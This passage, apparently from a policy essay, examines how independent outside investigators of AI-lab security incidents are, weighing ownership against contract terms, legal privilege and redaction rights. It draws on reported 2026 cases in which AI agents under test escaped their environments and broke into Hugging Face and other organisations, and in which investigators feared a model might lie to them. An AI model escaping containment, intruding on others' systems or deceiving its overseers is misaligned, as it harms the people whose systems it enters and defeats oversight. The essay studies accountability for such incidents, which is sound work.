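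A lab choosing between untied firms could therefore ask each one which of the lab's likely attackers it has encountered in its investigations, in what kind of organisation, and how recently. CrowdStrike and Volexity might give quite different answers about the same Chinese group. If two firms knew the same cases, the lab would gain little from hiring both. It would learn more by pairing a firm that has followed a group through cloud accounts with one that has found the same group inside office networks, even if the second firm was less well known.

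## Who pays and who sets the terms

Even a firm that no lab owns usually works for the lab it assesses. The lab picks the firm, decides what its staff can see and how long they can stay, and often has final approval over what they publish. If those powers shape an assessment more than shareholdings do, a Google subsidiary without those restrictions could tell the public more than an unconnected firm under a strict contract.

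The evidence for this view comes partly from interviews with people who handle break-ins at ordinary companies and partly from investigations at OpenAI and Anthropic in the second half of 2026.

### What lawyers keep out of the report

The most complete study is *Lessons Lost* (2023), by Daniel Woods, Rainer Böhme, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Schwarcz. They interviewed 69 experts, collected data on which companies do business together, and checked their findings at an online workshop. They found that cyber insurers send work to a small number of incident-response firms, drive down fees, and appoint lawyers to direct the investigators.

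Those lawyers often advise investigators not to write down how the victim should repair its defences, or not to produce a formal report at all. They also restrict access to any existing documents and add contracts and communication rules that slow the response.

The lawyers are worried about lawsuits because customers who sue over stolen data in the US can demand the company's internal documents, except those protected by legal privilege. Privilege covers confidential communication with lawyers and much of the material that a company prepares for a lawsuit. A lawyer who hires the investigators can therefore argue that their findings are part of the legal work and so privileged.

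The American bank Capital One lost that argument in 2020. Its law firm had engaged Mandiant, then part of FireEye, to investigate a theft of customer data, and a federal court ordered the bank to give the report to the customers suing it. Capital One already had a contract with Mandiant for such work before the theft, and it had shared the report with about 50 employees and four regulators. The court concluded that the bank would have commissioned much the same report without any lawsuit. But in a 2015 case, the court let the retailer Target keep most of its lawyers' investigation secret. Verizon had run two teams for Target, one for ordinary business purposes and one that reported to the lawyers.

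*How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) reports, from more than sixty interviews, that lawyers trying to avoid Capital One's result may insist on investigators who don't know the client's network, limit direct contact between investigators and client, and let few of the client's staff see the conclusions. As a result, the people who have to fix the network may not learn what was wrong with it. Schwarcz and colleagues want the law to protect incident-response material whether or not a lawyer is involved, so that companies have less reason to put lawyers in charge.

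The two studies share three writers and probably many of the interviews, so they aren't independent evidence. Investigators may also be inclined to blame lawyers. Neither study is about AI labs, and a lab worth hundreds of billions of dollars can probably choose its own investigators whatever its insurer prefers. The findings about lawyers are more likely to apply to labs, since a lab that suffers a serious breach can expect lawsuits.

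Ownership has almost no effect here. A lab's lawyers would give investigators the same advice whether they worked for Mandiant under FireEye, Mandiant under Google, or a firm with no parent company. Advice not to write a report could also weaken later assessments by others, because an auditor under the Illinois law would not have that report to read.

### Whom OpenAI called in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI engaged outside advisers, including CrowdStrike, "to validate key findings" and suggest improvements, according to its August 26 technical report. At OpenAI's request, METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, examined how the models had behaved.

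METR and Redwood published their own 91-page report on the same day as OpenAI's 37-page report, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. CrowdStrike doesn't appear to have published anything of its own about the case. In its blog post announcing the report, OpenAI again wrote that it had worked with CrowdStrike to validate its understanding. To validate is to check an existing finding, so CrowdStrike may have reviewed OpenAI's conclusions without investigating from scratch. Readers don't know what CrowdStrike saw, which findings it checked, or whether it disputed any of them.

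CrowdStrike is one of the most experienced firms that no lab owns, though it takes part in the Glasswing programme run by Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival. The public saw nothing from its experience that anyone could check. Confidential work of this kind may have helped OpenAI a great deal, but it gives outsiders little more than OpenAI's word.

Hugging Face also hired "outside cybersecurity forensic specialists", whom its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) doesn't name. The company published the disclosure on July 16, before anyone had connected the intrusion to OpenAI. It also reported the break-in to law enforcement. By late July, Hugging Face had published a 23-page account, while OpenAI had published seven bullet points, according to Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026). Hugging Face's account included code and evidence from its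 own systems, and OpenAI's later report was almost all text.

Hugging Face and OpenAI both paid for forensic help that outsiders can't inspect, but Hugging Face published far more evidence. It was the victim, so publishing details made it look competent and did it little harm. OpenAI had more to lose by publishing details, some of which might have helped other attackers. The companies' own interests seem to explain the difference better than anything about the firms they hired.

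### Six days at OpenAI

METR and Redwood worked under terms that are at least partly public. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) lists as contributors Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, who worked on contract to METR. They spent six days in total at OpenAI's offices, according to the report's opening, which the blog beSpacific (2026) reposted. METR took no payment. It stated that OpenAI made no redactions important to the report's conclusions, except those the report pointed out.

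OpenAI had planned for the investigation to last two days. A reader noted in a LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning* that OpenAI invited the team back twice to review more data and run more experiments, after gaps in the data had affected earlier versions of the report. The extra days suggest that OpenAI wasn't simply trying to end the investigation quickly.

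OpenAI limited the work to events between July 7 and July 13, though its own staff had already described related incidents going back to May and others after July 13. In a summary under the report's title, Greenblatt (2026) listed other subjects the agreement excluded: how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the intruders got into its systems, how good its own investigation was, and whether its planned repairs would help. The team didn't see OpenAI's report before publication and had no remit to confirm its contents.

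A security assessment would cover roughly those omitted subjects. The outsiders who could publish had therefore agreed not to judge OpenAI's defences, and the firm best qualified to judge them published nothing.

According to OpenAI, a monitoring tool raised an alarm on June 27, and the staff on call decided they didn't need to stop the test. They may have had good reasons. An independent security investigator could have interviewed them, looked at what they knew that day, and judged whether the same thing would happen again.

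OpenAI published that fact itself and admitted that earlier warning signs could have led to a quicker response. That counts against the suspicion that a lab in control of an investigation will hide everything embarrassing. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI hid nothing, because nobody outside has checked the rest.

Because the visit was short, the investigators used AI to read most of their roughly 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' private reasoning. A manual analysis would have been "completely infeasible" in the time, according to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026). Their main tool was OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. According to a reader's comment on LessWrong, METR estimated that the investigation used about $400,000 worth of computing, which OpenAI paid for.

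Wijk said the AI analysis was "very credulous" and often accepted the rogue agents' explanations, according to *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* in The Indian Express. The investigators didn't catch the model lying to them, but they weren't confident they would have noticed. With six months instead of six days, they could have read more of the transcripts themselves or compared several companies' models. They also couldn't question the model responsible for most of the attack, because OpenAI had shut it down and blocked access to it. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use it either.

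When Hugging Face staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial frontier models, the providers' safety filters blocked them, since a request full of real attack commands looks the same whether it comes from a hacker or an investigator. They instead ran GLM-5.2, a model with freely available weights, on Hugging Face's own machines, which also kept the evidence inside the company. Anyone who investigates a lab should probably have a capable model that the lab doesn't control.

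One critic, a LessWrong commenter, argued that the report "cannot be called an independent report in any sense", because OpenAI could redact it and could refuse to invite the same people next time. The commenter wanted access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates air crashes. But Greenblatt thought OpenAI had set an excellent precedent by handing over the transcripts.

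The critics are right about the leverage. But the report contained much that was probably unwelcome to OpenAI, and the critics got most of their evidence from METR's policy of explaining its terms. A firm that kept its contract confidential would have drawn less criticism, even for a worse report.

### One evaluator on four sets of terms

METR has also worked with Anthropic, under several different terms within three months. No lab owns METR, so comparing these engagements shows how changing the terms can matter even when ownership stays the same. The table includes CrowdStrike for contrast. All dates are publication or announcement dates in 2026.

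| Engagement | Access | Control over publication | What came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike for OpenAI (August 26) | Not public | Not public | A brief description by OpenAI |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI (August 26) | Three people, six days on site, one week of events | OpenAI could redact; METR could point out important redactions | 91 pages on model behaviour |
| METR on misalignment at Anthropic (October 20) | Anthropic's internal risk report only | Anthropic could redact or veto | A short review with no redactions |
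| METR team inside Anthropic (October 15) | Six people with company hardware, offices and internal tools | No prior approval; limited redactions | Work under way |
| METR on automated research at Anthropic (November 5) | About 11 weeks of internal data, plus interviews | Anthropic could redact non-public information; METR could disclose that it had | Two reports, with many redactions |

Anthropic's right of veto looks like the strictest condition in the table, but it had the least visible effect. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions during its review, though they made minor wording changes after its comments. They worked only from a document that Anthropic wrote, which probably left little confidential material to redact,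 and they called their own review relatively lightweight.

For the November work, METR saw far more, but Anthropic also redacted far more. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote "We redacted a lot" and accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). His reasons were commercial secrecy and the risk of showing other labs how to go faster. Both are plausible, and they would apply more strongly to a security assessment, because an unredacted report would directly help a thief.

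Readers can therefore learn almost nothing about an assessor's independence by counting redactions. It is more useful to know whether the assessor may disclose that the missing passages mattered. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) described every redaction that was important to its conclusions. METR was also free to disagree with Anthropic. It accepted that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

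NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment from the labs, though it does accept access to their models and free use of them. An ordinary security firm relies on client fees, so it would find a similar policy expensive. METR still depends on labs continuing to give it access, because without that it has nothing to evaluate.

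The team inside Anthropic has the most generous terms so far. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reported that the team can publish independent assessments of risks, incidents and safety practices without prior approval. Anthropic can still remove some material, including customer data, details of model design, and privileged information.

The exception for privileged information probably refers to legal privilege, in which case it could matter a great deal. If someone broke into Anthropic and its lawyers hired CrowdStrike to investigate, CrowdStrike's findings might count as privileged, and METR might have to leave them out. How much METR could publish about a theft could therefore depend on how Anthropic's lawyers organised the investigation.

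### The review of Anthropic's own incidents

On July 30 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations' systems during tests. It had searched 141,006 test runs after learning what had happened at OpenAI. A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic said it planned to work with METR on an independent review.

METR's review doesn't seem to have come out by late November. Its November work on automated research was a separate project, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* OpenAI's outside investigators published five weeks after the company admitted responsibility, and Anthropic's had taken nearly four months. The delay may well be the result of a broader inquiry, and readers who think six days at OpenAI was too short can't easily object to METR taking longer.

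While assembling transcripts in August for METR's review, Anthropic's staff found a batch that their first search had missed, which included a fourth incident from January. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious, according to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The staff found the fourth incident because they were preparing files for outside reviewers, and preparing them for a firm owned by Google might have had the same effect.

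### Irregular, tester and party to the event

All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in tests built by one outside partner, evidently Irregular, which Anthropic named as the partner in the first three. Irregular is a security company that tests how well AI models can hack and advises labs on protecting their models. Its chief executive co-wrote the RAND study of model weights.

Irregular's clients include Anthropic and OpenAI, and incidents at other labs have been traced to it. *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta shared one testing vendor. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* called this a problem in the evaluation supply chain. The OpenAI incident involving Irregular was separate from the attack on Hugging Face, and OpenAI has treated it that way, according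 to Dubach's personal blog post *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*.

Irregular would largely pass the ownership tests used to count unconnected firms. It is not known to hold shares in any lab, and no lab is known to hold shares in it. But some of its investors have ties to the labs. According to press reports, Sequoia Capital and Redpoint Ventures led an $80 million investment that Irregular announced in September 2025, and Assaf Rappaport, the chief executive of Wiz, which Google now owns, also invested. Sequoia has invested in OpenAI and xAI and, according to press reports in early 2026, was also investing in Anthropic.

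A venture fund with a minority stake probably doesn't control Irregular, so these links resemble BlackRock's shares in Dragos more than Temasek's ownership of Sygnia. Sequoia would lose money if any of three labs suffered, so it at least has no obvious favourite among them.

Irregular's customers are the bigger concern. A firm that specialises in testing frontier models must get much of its income from a few labs. Irregular doesn't publish its accounts, but its dependence on one client could easily exceed the benchmarks that auditors use in other fields. Neither Irregular nor CrowdStrike belongs to a lab, but losing OpenAI as a customer would barely affect CrowdStrike's income and would noticeably reduce Irregular's.

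Irregular's staff are experts on how models behave in such tests, but they also built the environment that was mistakenly connected to the open internet. Anyone investigating the incidents would want their advice and would also have to question them as people who might be at fault.

Anthropic also had an interest in the answer. It wrote that its internal security "was not a contributing factor" because the models had not needed to escape from anything. That is a fair description, since another company ran the environment and it was already open, but it also places the security failure with a supplier. In the same post, though, Anthropic blamed two faults in its models' behaviour and admitted that it had relied on a single layer of defence. Irregular might prefer to stress the models' recklessness or Anthropic's failure to watch the tests as they ran. Neither company has much reason to quarrel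 with the other in public.

In a letter of September 2, US Representative Greg Casar (2026) asked Anthropic whether anyone there or at Irregular had noticed unusual traffic before July 23, and whose job it had been to review the network logs. He had already asked about the traffic in August and considered the reply insufficient. He also asked Anthropic to publish METR's findings in full and to give a date for publication. An outside investigator with both companies' logs could determine who was supposed to be monitoring the traffic, provided the terms of the investigation covered Irregular as well as Anthropic.

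Anthropic has since asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to follow certain practices, such as confirming before each test that the environment is sealed and having a monitor that can stop a run. The rules are sensible, but they mean that labs set the security requirements for their own evaluators, and a lab could use such requirements to turn away an evaluator it disliked. There is no sign that Anthropic has done so.

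METR also tests models, so it could end up in Irregular's position. METR (2026) reports that an initial scan of its own evaluations found no evidence that agents had hacked anyone. The post is mainly about attacks on METR, including one in March in which intruders stole a key that gave access to publicly available models. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive, but it has only a few dozen staff and now has six people working inside Anthropic, which foreign intelligence services will have noticed. Google can protect Mandiant's files with resources that METR doesn't have.

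### The letter to the White House

On July 30 a coalition of AI policy and safety groups asked the Trump administration to take the choice of investigator away from OpenAI. According to MeriTalk, the groups urged the administration in a letter to work with independent auditors to establish how the Hugging Face breach happened, whether existing safeguards and reporting arrangements were adequate, and how to prevent a repeat. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation and Brendan Steinhauser of The Alliance for Secure AI led the letter. Other signatories included people from the Future of Life Institute, Public Citizen and FAR.AI.

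OpenAI later excluded two of those subjects, its safeguards and its plans for prevention, from METR's work. A government investigation could have covered both. Most of the signatories want tighter regulation, so they had their own reasons to ask for an investigation, but they were trying to fill a real gap.

METR made a similar proposal at about the same time. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wanted labs to keep systematic records of such incidents and investigate the worst in depth, ideally using independent researchers or at least having them review the work. METR would be an obvious candidate for that role.

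The detailed accounts that followed in August came from OpenAI and from people it had invited. Representative Suhas Subramanyam pointed out that labs still report these incidents voluntarily. He co-sponsors the FRONTIER Act and has asked to co-sponsor the AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan proposal for independent oversight. As late as November, ETV Bharat wrote that the administration was encouraging AI companies to police themselves.

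Washington also had no standing body for the job, since the Cyber Safety Review Board no longer had any members. Even that board, backed by the government's leverage as a Microsoft customer, had to ask Microsoft repeatedly before the company corrected a public statement. An investigator whom OpenAI has invited for six days has only that long to press for corrections.

### What an unowned firm gains

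A lab can show more to a firm that no AI developer owns than to a rival's subsidiary. OpenAI let METR's team read its agents' raw reasoning, but it seems unlikely to show the same files to Mandiant while Mandiant's owner, Google, trains Gemini. The extra access may improve an assessment more than better motives would.

Unowned firms have a smaller advantage in motives, because they want the lab's next contract, even though they have no parent's stake to consider. How much that contract matters depends on the firm's size and how many other customers it has. Laws that forbid payment by result, as in Illinois, don't remove this incentive, because a lab can reward a lenient firm by hiring it again. Among the unowned firms, CrowdStrike is probably in a better position to offend a lab than Irregular is, and METR is in a better position than either because it refuses payment, as long as the labs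 keep giving it access.

If two firms had identical contracts and similar experience, a lab or government should prefer the one with no ownership ties to an AI developer. But contracts are rarely identical, and in 2026 they affected what the public learned more than ownership did. Two organisations without such ties worked on the same incident at OpenAI, and one published 91 pages while the other apparently published none. If Mandiant had examined OpenAI's defences and signed a public report that disclosed Google's interests, readers could have used the report to argue about bias.

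The comparison is limited because CrowdStrike and METR did different jobs, and publishing details of a network's weak points is riskier than publishing an analysis of how models behaved. Also, no tied firm investigated a lab and published the result in 2026, so the claim that terms outweigh ownership rests only on unowned firms. A parent company might interfere in ways that would not appear in any contract with the lab.

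Labs could give up some control without exposing their defences. CrowdStrike could have signed a page listing the findings it checked, the records it saw, and any point on which it disagreed with OpenAI. The page would have contained nothing a hacker could use, and outsiders would have learned whether the most experienced investigators on the case accepted OpenAI's account.
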